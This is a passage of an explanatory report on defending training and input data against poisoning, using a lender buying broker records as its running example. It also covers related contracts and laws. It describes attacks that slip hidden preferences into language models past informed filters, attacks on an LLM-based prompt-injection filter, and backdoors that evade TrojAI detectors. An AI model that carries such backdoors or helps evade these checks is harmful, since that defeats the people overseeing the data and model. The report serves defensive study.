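About one alarm in 445 is real. At one minute per record, checking every flagged record would take roughly 1,670 hours, or about a year's work for one person. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about one legitimate record in 44,000.

A developer who can spare the data can discard every flagged record without checking any of them. This would remove 1% of the dataset and leave 25 poisoned records. Souly and colleagues found that even 100 poisoned documents failed to plant the gibberish backdoor, so the filter would probably have defeated that attack. The attacker would need to place about 2,500 documents to get 250 past the filter.

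Discarding the flagged 1% is reasonable for web text but less so for loan records, because the flagged records would include honest firms with unusual finances. A risk model trained without them would probably estimate the risk of similar firms badly.

Counting flagged records by supplier can help too. If all 250 poisoned records came from one broker that supplied 5,000, the filter would flag about 5.5% of that broker's records, compared with 1% elsewhere. The lender could then investigate one broker instead of 100,000 records. An attacker would have to spread the poisoned records across several suppliers to avoid this, which is harder.

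### When the attacker knows the filter

The 90% in this example is an assumption, and an attacker who knows how a filter works will try to lower that figure. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that got past filters even when the filters' operators knew exactly how the attack worked.

The researchers gave Gemma-3, an open model from Google, a hidden instruction to love a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom, and asked it to answer ordinary questions briefly. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 search patterns or that another language model flagged as hinting at the subject. The remaining answers looked harmless. For example, the model answered "A software intermediary" when asked what an API is.

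Other models still picked up the preference when trained on these answers. The researchers measured this by asking each model, in 50 different ways, for its favourite thing of a certain kind. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the chosen subject.

The strongest filter was a language model given a full description of the attack, including the chosen subject. The researchers also tried having a language model rewrite every answer. The table shows how often the trained model named the subject in four of the eight main tests.

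| Model trained on the answers | Subject | After removing a random 10% | After the informed filter | After rewriting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |

In the main tests, no filter caught more than 6% of the poisoned answers. Two of the filters flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean dataset, so they could barely tell poisoned data from clean. The same kinds of filter caught every example of an older attack that used an obvious trigger word.

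Rewriting reduced GPT-4.1 mini's preference for Reagan by more than two thirds, although Draganov and colleagues call the effect "marginal". It did not reliably stop the attack, and rewriting every answer could also damage good training data.

The attack's success depends on the percentage of the training data that is poisoned. The main tests poisoned all of it, but in further tests, a dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. By contrast, the number of poisoned examples mattered most for the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. Someone who can add only a few answers to a large dataset would probably achieve little, but a vendor who supplies the whole dataset could use the attack. The researchers did not test whether human reviewers would notice the poisoning.

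*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) also describes a filter that removes hidden instructions from text just before an assistant reads it. The filter is itself a language model, so an attacker can target it directly, for instance by asking it to pass on an instruction as clean data. Handwritten attacks of this kind succeeded less than 1% of the time. The paper also says that a stronger kind of attack, in which a language model keeps rewriting the text until it works, has broken all existing defences. The lender should not rely on the 1% figure if an attacker can automate the rewriting.

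### When several sources agree

Comparing sources can expose a false record that looks normal, as when two brokers gave different turnover figures for the joinery firm. Agreement between sources is useful evidence only if they got their information separately.

Suppose each of two sources gives the same false turnover for 5% of firms. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong about a particular firm is:

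*0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%*

If the second source copies the first, the chance is still 5%. It stays at 5% even with ten copies, such as those that repeated the joinery director's false filing, and an attacker only has to falsify the original.

The lender therefore needs to know where each source got the figure. If it doesn't know, shared mistakes can reveal copying. For example, two directories that misspell a street in the same way probably have a common source. A better check is to compare the turnover with a record the director does not write, such as payments into the firm's bank account. Those can be faked too, but that takes more effort than typing a number.

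Software can also miscount agreement. *SMSR* (2026) examines a defence that runs an AI system several times and chooses the most common answer. If the software compares exact wording, a few identical false answers can win because the correct ones are all worded differently. Comparing the answers' meanings instead cut the attack's success rate by a factor of about 2.5, to 37.8%.

These were repeated runs of one system, not separate sources, but the same mistake can happen with news articles. Three accurate reports may describe a firm's finances in different words, while two false ones repeat the same sentence. The lender should first identify the claim in each report, then count how many independent sources support each claim.

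### Letting separately trained models vote

Partition voting limits the effect of poisoned records without anyone having to find them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and uses the models' most common answer.

Suppose 50 models assess a loan application, and 35 predict that the firm will repay while 15 predict that it will default. An attacker who corrupts one part can change at most one model's vote. The result would then be 34 to 16, so the gap shrinks by two. After nine corrupted parts, the vote is still 26 to 24. A tenth could produce a tie, so the guarantee stops at nine:

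*corrupted parts that cannot change the result = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − 1) ÷ 2, rounded down*

The 1 allows for a tie-breaking rule that favours the runner-up. The calculation does not depend on how clever the attack is, because it already assumes that one bad record gives the attacker full control of a model's vote.

Levine and Feizi use a hash of each record to decide which part it belongs to, so their guarantee holds up to a certain number of altered records. The lender is more worried about a corrupt supplier, which could alter thousands. It can keep all of a supplier's data in one part, so that the supplier controls at most one vote, however many records it falsifies. A 35 to 15 result is then safe against any nine corrupt suppliers. Several suppliers can share a part, so the lender doesn't need exactly 50 of them.

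Spreading each supplier's records across the parts breaks this guarantee. A supplier with 250 poisoned records distributed at random among 50 parts would probably reach all or nearly all of them:

*expected number of clean parts = 50 × (49 ÷ 50)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.3*

In the worst case, one corrupt supplier could then change every vote. In practice, five bad records might not be enough to change a model's answer, but the lender could no longer prove that the result was safe.

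The lender must divide the data by the account that delivered it, because a dishonest supplier could write anything in a field called "source". If suppliers share an owner or copy from one another, the lender must also put them in the same part. Otherwise, a false record that reaches five brokers in five parts may change five votes.

A lender with few brokers gets a smaller guarantee. With five brokers, each in its own part, a unanimous vote is safe against two corrupt brokers, a vote of 4 to 1 against one, and a vote of 3 to 2 against none. If one broker supplies half of the data, the other four models split the remaining half. A model trained only on one broker's customers may also learn very little about joinery firms.

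The guarantee covers poisoned training data, including backdoors, but not false information in the application being scored. All 50 models would receive the same false £900,000 figure, so they could all score the application wrongly.

### What partition voting costs

Each model learns from only a fraction of the data, so it is usually less accurate. Levine and Feizi measured this on standard image collections. The last column shows how many training images could be added or removed with at least half of the test results still certain to hold.

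| Test images | Number of parts | Accuracy without an attack | Altered training images withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Animals and vehicles | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Animals and vehicles | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

More parts can give a larger guarantee, but only if the models stay accurate enough for their predictions to agree. For digits, which are easy to learn, 3,000 parts gave more protection than 1,200, whereas for animals and vehicles, 250 parts gave less protection and lower accuracy than 50.

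The loss of accuracy can be much smaller if the lender doubts only the outcomes, such as "repaid" or "defaulted", and trusts the other fields. Levine and Feizi tested a version in which every model learned from all the images but only from its own part's labels. With 250 parts, its accuracy on images of animals and vehicles was 90.3%, and half of the results could withstand 124 changed labels. This version also used a different training method, which probably explains some of the improvement. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) reports that a few parts with robust models can give stronger guarantees than a very large number of parts, which would also take a lot of computation to train.

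Training 16 models need not take longer than training one, since each can be smaller and has less data to learn from. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) reports a test on 1.3 million small images in which training took 2.9 hours for 16 models and 5.3 hours for a single large one. But classifying 50,000 images took 119 seconds instead of 15, because all 16 models had to process every image. The lender would hardly notice such a delay on a loan application, but a company that makes millions of predictions an hour would.

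Language models are harder to protect this way, because they write one token at a time and a change to an early token affects all the later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) offers two guarantees. The first covers any change to the text, while the second covers only changes that produce a particular harmful output, such as the wrong recipient in a bank transfer. The second is more useful when harmless differences in wording don't matter. In practical tests, voting reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to less than 6%. However, every answer requires running many models, and the researchers describe the resulting delay as an unsolved problem.

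### A trial training run

Before using the broker's file, the lender can train two risk models, one with the new data and one without it, and test both on past loans whose outcomes it knows. If the new data makes predictions worse, the lender can reject it without knowing whether the cause is an attack or poor record-keeping. The test loans must come from a source the lender already trusts, because false records in a test set supplied by the new broker could make the poisoned model look better.

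Overall accuracy will not reveal every attack, since the poisoned medical models described earlier scored as well as clean ones on standard tests. The lender should also look for individual loans that the two models score very differently. If those loans all involve one trade or one broker, the lender should check the training records for that trade or broker. This comparison will still miss a backdoor triggered by loans of exactly £61,370 unless the test data includes such a loan.

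### Looking for backdoors in a finished model

The lender may also want to examine a model that another company trained, without access to the training data. IARPA's TrojAI programme developed detectors for this situation, and Reese and colleagues describe two main methods.

Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in the model's parameters. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the detector's developers have reference models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It needs much more computing power, but it was arguably the more successful method in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew larger.

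The programme scored detectors on how well they told backdoored models from clean ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Four teams' best detectors scored 1 on the official set of language models, but that set included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When Reese and colleagues tried the four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely and fell to roughly 0.5 in the worst case. In a similar test on models that answer questions about a text, the median score dropped by less than 0.05, so less reliable backdoors are not always harder to find.

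An unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker. If it works 30% of the time and a fraudster submits ten applications, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%, assuming the attempts are independent.

Some detectors were also tuned too closely to the competitions. They worked well on a new model design but were very sensitive to changes in training, such as a different learning rate. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team. False alarms were a problem throughout, partly because of the accidental backdoors mentioned earlier.

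The programme did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters, so these results may not hold for the largest commercial models. The lender also could not use weight analysis on a model it reaches only through a supplier's online service.

Questioning a model can reveal an unwanted preference. In the experiment by Draganov and colleagues, a language model judged the answers to direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" It flagged every test of a model with a preference that needed no trigger, but also 30% of tests of a clean model. It did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

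### Monitoring after release

Government agencies also recommend repeating the performance tests after release and monitoring the system's inputs and outputs. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests recording which software functions a model normally uses during development and testing, so that operators can spot a change later. If the lender's assistant, which only summarises documents, suddenly tries to open a network connection, the lender should stop it. Monitoring function use would not detect a wrong turnover figure in a summary.

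The lender can compare the risk model's predictions with actual repayments separately for each broker. Suppose the model predicts that five of the new broker's next 100 borrowers will default, but 12 do. If the model were right and the loans independent, a result at least this bad would occur less than 1% of the time. The lender should then stop training on that broker's data and return to the previous model while it investigates. However, this comparison may take many months, and the lender will already have made the loans.

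## What do contracts and laws demand of data suppliers and buyers?

If someone tampers with the data, the supplier's obligations to the buyer depend mainly on their contract. The laws discussed here require companies to publish information or take reasonable care over accuracy, but none guarantees the buyer correct data.

### Contract terms that matter after tampering

Suppose the lender is negotiating with its new broker. A warranty is a promise by the broker that something is true, and the lender can claim damages if it is not. The broker could reasonably warrant where its records come from, but it would be unwise to warrant that every turnover figure is correct, because applicants type the figures themselves. The lender could instead ask the broker to warrant a procedure, for example that an employee compared each turnover figure with the applicant's filed accounts.

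An audit right lets the lender inspect how the broker works. If the lender suspected tampering, it would mostly want the logs showing who edited which record, so the contract should also require the broker to keep them. A loan may take a year or more to default, and by then the broker may have deleted any logs it wasn't required to keep.

A breach notice clause that mentions only unauthorised access and disclosure is designed for theft. The lender also needs prompt notice of unauthorised changes. If the two databases synchronise every night, the lender could receive altered records 30 times before a 30-day notice arrives.

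The lender can use a list of subcontractors to see who else could change the data, such as a call centre that types in applications. The list may not include the software those companies use, and the attackers reached Mercor through software.

Privacy terms usually require a supplier to delete data when the contract ends, but an investigator needs an old copy to compare with the current one. The lender can partly solve this by keeping its own dated copy of each delivery for a fixed period. A liability limit caps what the broker has to pay if something goes wrong, often at one year's fees.

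Official model clauses cover some of these points for personal data. The European Commission's 2021 standard clauses for companies that process personal data on another's behalf cover audits, subcontractors, breach notice and the return or deletion of data. A separate set from the same year covers transfers abroad. Under that set, when two companies each use the data for their own purposes, either must tell the other without undue delay if it learns that the data is inaccurate. This term would suit poisoned records, and a British lender and broker could copy it and extend it to company data, which the Commission's clauses don't cover.

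### What "known" leaves out

In May 2025, the NSA and its partners advised buyers to "strongly consider" requiring dataset and model providers to formally certify that their systems are "free from known compromised data". This advice does not oblige suppliers to provide such a certification.

The word "known" leaves out poisoning that nobody has discovered, which would probably include a few hundred poisoned documents among millions. A supplier that never checks its data can sign truthfully, and more easily than one that investigates and finds something suspicious. The wording also doesn't specify whose knowledge counts, or whether the supplier must tell the buyer about something it learns a month later.

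Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems*, a law firm's summary, says the certification attests that the data is "free from compromise". A buyer who copied that wording into a contract would ask for a promise that hardly any supplier could honestly make. Another law firm's summary, Alston & Bird's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* (2025), recommends requiring vendors to verify the integrity and lawful sourcing of their data. Lawful sourcing matters for copyright and privacy, but a properly licensed dataset can still contain a backdoor.

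There is still a fairly good case for certification. It costs little, and someone at the supplier has to ask colleagues about past incidents before signing. If the supplier signs despite knowing about an incident, the buyer has a much simpler claim than if the contract hadn't mentioned incidents. Certification can also stop a dataset from being resold once its problems are public. An honest supplier can sign a statement about what it knows, but few suppliers who read the contract would agree to an absolute guarantee.

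How much a certificate reduces the risk depends on the checks behind it. Suppose 2% of the datasets on offer are poisoned, and suppliers' checks detect half of these and never flag a clean one. If suppliers certify only datasets that pass:

*chance that a certified dataset is poisoned = (0.02 × 0.5) ÷ (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5) ≈ 1%*

Without any checks, the chance stays at 2%, even if every supplier signs in good faith.

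The NSA and its partners seem to recognise this. They call filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and say suppliers should ideally attest to their methods and provide evidence, such as test results. They also want curators of web datasets to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material when they publish it. This would be a better model for the lender's contract, because a supplier would have to check its data before it could honestly claim to have done its best.

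### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts most of its duties on providers, the companies that develop an AI system or model (or have one developed) and market it or put it into service under their own name. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Credit assessment is one of the listed fields, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

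| Provision | Whom it binds | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | Managing the quality and origin of data | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Resistance to attacks, including poisoning | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 25(4) | Those providers and their suppliers | A written agreement on information and assistance | December 2027 or August 2028 |
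| Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | A public summary of training content | August 2025 for new models |

Article 10 comes closest to demanding correct data. The European Commission's text of *Article 10* requires datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". Providers must also have suitable practices for collecting, labelling and cleaning data and for dealing with its origin. The Commission's summary above the text says "free of errors" without "to the best extent possible", though the Commission notes that such summaries are not binding.

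Article 10 of the AI Act covers data for training, validation and testing. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act treats "input data", from which a running system produces its output, as a separate category. A false turnover figure that the lender's software looks up is therefore input data. Article 10 would apply only if the figure later entered a training set. Another article requires companies that use a high-risk system to ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative, but it does not mention errors.

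The European Commission's text of *Article 15* names data poisoning and requires providers to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to it. It also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether that phrase would cover a sham applicant who only fills in a public form.

A supplier does not become a provider just by selling data. Article 25(4) could still affect it, because a provider must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tools, services, components or processes for a high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The European Commission's text of *Article 25* doesn't list data as a separate item. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026),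 a report from a European think tank, says that the rule covers "input suppliers", and a recital to the Act mentions components and services for model training. A vendor that labels examples therefore seems to be covered, but it is less certain whether a broker that only delivers a file of old loans is. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* exempts some open-source models from other documentation duties, but not from this one. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*.

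According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, providers must use an official template that requires them to list the websites that supplied the most data. This list is more useful to copyright holders than to someone looking for poisoned data, because an expired domain that supplied a few hundred pages would hardly be among a model's largest sources.

Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. As of late 2026, no fine over a training summary appears to be public, and the high-risk duties are not yet enforceable.

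### Disclosure in California, accuracy in US credit reports

California's AB 2013 resembles Article 53. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI systems available to Californians have had to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, according to Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator*. The summary must address twelve topics, according to a court order quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). These include the datasets' sources, when the developer collected the data and whether the developer cleaned or modified them, but not whether anyone else did.

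A developer could therefore comply with AB 2013 by accurately describing a poisoned dataset. This is not a fault in the law, because it was not meant to ensure that the data itself is accurate. California's attorney general told an appeals court that the law helps consumers choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). If researchers found that somebody had poisoned a public dataset, the summaries that developers disclose might still help by showing which of them had used it.

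AB 2013 sets no penalty, so California would have to rely on more general laws to enforce it. The AI company xAI has challenged it in court, arguing, among other things, that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the state had declined to rule out acting against xAI. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that an appeals panel seemed sceptical of the company's arguments on 18 November. The panel had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). There appears to be no public case of the state penalising anyone under AB 2013.

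The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US federal law from 1970, sets accuracy rules for reports about individuals that businesses use for decisions on matters such as credit, insurance and jobs. A consumer reporting agency, such as a credit bureau, must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". A bank that supplies information to the agency must not report anything it knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, is inaccurate. If it regularly supplies information and later finds a mistake, it must promptly send a correction.

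The Act also lets individuals dispute an entry. The agency then generally has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. After a deletion, the individual can ask the agency to notify businesses that recently received the report. This addresses the problem of old copies better than AB 2013 or the EU AI Act does, but it depends on someone noticing the error.

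Courts enforce the accuracy rule. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a credit bureau had compared only names when it marked people as possible matches for a government list of suspected terrorists and other criminals. A jury found its procedures unreasonable. In 2021, the US Supreme Court allowed damages on this point only for the 1,853 of the 8,185 people in the case whose reports had gone to other businesses.

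However, the standard applies to an agency's procedures, so an agency that carefully copies a forged record may not have broken the law. The New Jersey study of background checks showed that reports can also be wrong despite the law.

### Who has to fix a poisoned broker record?

Suppose an intruder breaks into the broker's CRM and changes the joinery firm's recorded turnover from £300,000 to £900,000. The lender copies the figure and approves the £60,000 loan. None of the three laws would require the broker to correct the figure.

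The EU AI Act would not normally apply to a British lender whose system's output is used only in Britain. Even in the EU, the Act's high-risk category for credit covers systems that assess individuals, so a model that scores only limited companies falls outside it. AB 2013 applies to developers of generative AI, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to reports on individuals in the United States.

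Data protection law doesn't cover a limited company's turnover, but it would help if the intruder had changed the director's home address, which is personal data. Under British and EU rules, an unauthorised alteration of personal data is a breach, just as theft is. The broker would have to tell the regulator within 72 hours if possible, unless the change was unlikely to put anyone at risk. It would also have to pass any correction on to the companies that had received the address, unless that was impossible or took disproportionate effort.

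| | The joinery company's turnover, in Britain | A sole trader's personal data, in the EU | An individual's credit report, in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must correct it? | Whoever the contract names | The broker and the lender, each in its own records | The agency, and the business that supplied the entry |
| Who must tell whom? | The broker tells the lender, if the contract says so | The broker tells the regulator of a risky breach and sends the lender the correction | The supplier sends the agency a correction, and a lender that refuses credit because of the report tells the applicant |
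| Who bears the loss on a bad loan? | The lender, apart from what it can recover | The same | The same |

From December 2027, Articles 10 and 15 could also apply to the lender in the sole trader's case, because it developed the risk model and would be the model's provider. The lender would then have to show that it managed its training data properly and had suitable measures against poisoning. It could not pass that duty to the broker by contract, but it could require the broker to help.

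The loss stays with the lender in every column because these laws mainly protect the people the data describes. The lender has to rely on its contract. Suppose the intruder changed the records of five firms, the lender lost £60,000 on each, and the contract caps the broker's liability at its annual fees of £20,000:

*loss left with the lender = £300,000 − £20,000 = £280,000*

Even the £20,000 is uncertain, because the lender would have to prove that the broker broke the contract and that the altered figures led to the loans. If the broker had promised only to take reasonable care, and had done so, it might owe nothing. A higher cap would be worth little if a small broker could not pay, so the lender should also ask for insurance and check that the policy covers altered data as well as stolen data.

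## How long should new data wait before it is used?

New data should wait a few days if someone is likely to find problems in that time, but there is little reason to wait if nobody is checking it. The lender bears most of the loss when it acts on an altered record, so it has good reason to hold new data back. But waiting also delays correct data, and a model that relies on old data can make more mistakes.

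### What stale data costs

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) tested several retraining schedules on artificial data, network traffic and past loans from the lender LendingClub, with changes introduced at known points. When the model stayed fixed between retrainings, accuracy after a change differed by 15 to 55 percentage points depending on the schedule, but the schedule hardly mattered if the model learned a little from every outcome as it arrived.

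Learning from each record immediately is a poor solution for anyone worried about poisoning, because it would leave no time to check the record. The large losses are also not typical, because Dasari used only real datasets in which a change over time clearly harmed the model. Three of the five candidates failed this screening, including a set of 590,000 transactions for fraud detection, in which the inputs changed considerably but accuracy did not consistently fall.

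*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) used the same fraud data and did find a decline. An unchanged model's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of frauds caught, fell from 0.27 in the first of four test periods to 0.20 in the last. However, models trained on newer data declined too, and their scores were only 6.4% to 9.5% higher than the old model's. The best model for the first period was trained on data from the third, so recency alone does not explain even this small advantage. Fraud also became rarer between the first and last periods, which tends to lower the F1 score.

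Old data is a clearer weakness when criminals keep changing their methods. Some malware contacts its operators through newly generated domain names, which detectors try to recognise. *DRIFT* (2026) reports that detectors trained on recent data had low error rates at first but deteriorated rapidly on names from one or two years later. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) found that malware classifiers were much more accurate on average when they were regularly retrained.

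These malware studies measured staleness over much longer periods than a few days in quarantine. Training data for fraud detection is already old, because the true outcome arrives 30 to 180 days after the decision, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). An extra week makes little difference to a training example that is six months old, but it matters a lot to a joinery firm waiting for a loan, or to a lender that needs to know who the firm's directors are today.

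### Holding back a copy of Wikipedia

Delay is a good defense against frontrunning, in which a false edit has to survive only until the scheduled copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated how much it would help to copy articles in random order and to hold each copy back to allow time for corrections.

A random order helps most if the copying takes much longer than volunteers need to deal with vandalism, which is 2.5 hours on average on the English edition. If the copying took 24 hours:

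*share of articles protected = 1 − (2.5 ÷ 24) ≈ 90%*

A false edit that stays online for 2.5 hours has about a one in ten chance of being there when the software visits the page. This assumes that the attacker does not use other accounts to restore the edit after a volunteer removes it.

If Wikipedia held the copy back instead, it would have to accept corrections only from trusted editors during the wait, because attackers could otherwise use that time to remove accurate text. Of the false edits they reverted, volunteers removed about 50% within five minutes and 90% within a day. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would cut the share of these edits left in the copy from about 50% to 10%. Copies of the English Wikipedia are already more than a week apart, so a one-day wait would make little difference to developers.

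The remaining edits are probably in articles that few people watch, and smaller editions have fewer volunteers. The NSA and its partners recommend both methods but warn that they rely on trusted curators who can recognise a malicious edit. A subtle change that looks correct to a human reader could go uncorrected however long the wait.

### Waiting before installing new software

The best evidence for waiting comes from software packages. Update tools can propose or install a new release within minutes of publication, before anyone has had time to find malicious code in it. A cooldown is a fixed period during which the tool ignores a new release.

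*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. Half of the 41 malicious releases were online for about three hours or less. A one-day cooldown before using new releases would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day cooldown 40. The one-day cooldown would have stopped the malicious LiteLLM versions that led to the Mercor breach.

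An earlier review by the developer William Woodruff reached a similar result. In eight of the ten attacks he examined, the attacker had less than a week to do harm, according to Andrew Nesbitt's *package managers need to cool down* (2026). Both sets of figures cover only discovered attacks, so they overstate how well waiting protects against attacks in general. GitHub acknowledges in *The case for a cooldown* that waiting does little against a backdoor that lies dormant in a release.

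Cooldowns were fairly rare at first. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had adopted one in Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, by the end of April 2026. Seven days was the most common choice. GitHub has since made a three-day wait the default (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Other tools wait from two hours to 21 days, so there is no agreement on the right period.

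Cooldowns have also met a moral objection. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Cal Paterson argues that they work because someone else installs the malicious release first and gets hacked. He would prefer an upload queue, in which the site that distributes packages holds every new release for a few days so that security scanners can examine it before the public can install it.

In *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, Brockmeier (2026) reports Woodruff's reply that people who use cooldowns mostly rely on security companies, which earn money by finding malware quickly. Woodruff agreed that upload queues would be better, but thought it would be hard to take instant publication away from programmers who are used to it.

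His reply works less well for AI data. Security companies can download a public package and scan it, but they never see the file of past loans that a broker sends to the lender. If the lender puts the file aside for a week without checking it, a false turnover figure will be just as hard to spot afterwards. Public records are somewhere in between. A director might notice a false filing about her own company within days, but only if she looks at the register or receives an alert.

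### A simple model of the wait

The following model is an illustration with invented figures. It adds the expected loss from bad data to the cost of delay:

*expected cost = L × exp(−r × d) + s × d*

L is the expected loss if a company uses a batch of data at once, r is the daily rate at which people find bad data, s is the cost of each day's delay and d is the number of days. The first part of the cost falls during the wait, because someone may find the bad data before it does harm. The second part rises. The total is lowest when another day would cost as much as it saves:

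*r × L × exp(−r × d) = s*

*d = ln(r × L ÷ s) ÷ r*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If r × L is no greater than s, even the first day of waiting costs more than it saves, so the company should not wait. The table uses L = $10,000 and s = $200.

| Daily rate of discovery (r) | Best wait | Bad data still undiscovered | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None | 100% | $10,000 |
| 0.05 | 18.3 days | 40% | $7,670 |
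| 0.5 | 6.4 days | 4% | $1,690 |
| 2 | 2.3 days | 1% | $560 |

Mediocre checking calls for the longest wait, because waiting isn't worth the money when checking is very poor, and a couple of days are enough when it is very good. Raising the checking rate from 0.05 to 0.5 saves almost $6,000 per batch and shortens the wait by nearly 12 days, so a company should usually improve its checks before it extends the wait.

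The harm from each day of waiting also varies. Even a few minutes may be too long for a trading program like those blamed for the market's reaction to the false Associated Press tweet.

The model is too optimistic because it assumes a constant rate of discovery. If the rate were constant, malicious packages with a median life of 3.1 hours would have a discovery rate of about 5.4 a day, and fewer than 1% of them would last longer than a day. In Santos-Grueiro's data, a one-day wait would have missed five of the 41, or 12%. People seem to find most attacks quickly and a few much more slowly.

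Some bad data may escape every check. Suppose such data causes half of the $10,000 loss, and checks find the other bad data at a daily rate of 0.5. The best wait falls only slightly, to 5.1 days, but the expected cost rises from $1,690 to about $6,410. Waiting longer would not help, because $5,000 of that cost does not depend on the wait.

A company can roughly estimate its own detection rate by planting false records in a quarantined batch and timing how long its checks take to find them. It should make some of the records subtle and remove them all before releasing the batch. If the checks have found none after a week, the wait is probably achieving very little.

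### Is gradual change a sign of drift?

The NSA and its partners offer a rule of thumb that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. They base it on the view that attackers often want to change a model's behaviour quickly and significantly. This may be true of an intruder who expects to lose access soon, but a broker that sends data every month could change the model's behaviour slowly.

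In *ANTIDOTE* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested a slow attack called "boiling frog" poisoning. It targeted a detector that learned the normal pattern of traffic on a large computer network and raised an alarm when traffic was unusual. The detector retrained on new traffic at regular intervals. The simulated attacker added a little extra traffic and increased the amount each week. The detector gradually came to treat the extra traffic as normal, which made it more likely to miss a later attack that flooded the network.

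The lender could make the same mistake. Suppose its software raises an alarm whenever the average turnover in a broker's applications is more than 10% higher than in the previous month. A dishonest broker who inflates the figures by another 5% each month will never trigger it:

*increase after 12 months = 1.05¹² − 1 ≈ 80%*

If the software instead compared each month with a fixed starting month, it would raise an alarm in the second month, when the increase reached 10.25%. But inflation and real growth would eventually trigger the alarm too. The lender would then have to check a sample of the figures against bank payments, which should show any real growth.

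A quarantine offers little protection against this attack, because each month's batch looks normal both when it arrives and when the wait ends. The lender has to keep old batches to see the trend. *ANTIDOTE* also introduces a detector that gives less weight to extreme values, and poisoning affected it much less.

Standard drift detection can fail in the same way. Dasari tested ADWIN, a widely used method that compares a model's recent errors with its earlier ones, and found that it missed gradual drift. It would probably miss gradual malicious changes too. On the fraud data, it raised so many false alarms that, in 51 of 54 trial settings, they used up the entire allowance of retrainings before the change it was supposed to detect.

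Ordinary data also changes so much that an attacker's changes could easily go unnoticed. In each of Ozechi's test periods, between 54% and 70% of the 376 input fields differed significantly from the training period, although the relationship between the inputs and fraud showed no detectable change. An alarm for every changed field would have gone off more than 200 times per period.

The rule can still help staff decide what to investigate first. A sudden change deserves quick attention even if the cause turns out to be a new unit of measurement, because the model may be making bad predictions in the meantime. But staff should not dismiss a slow change as drift until they know what caused it.

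### Fast and slow paths

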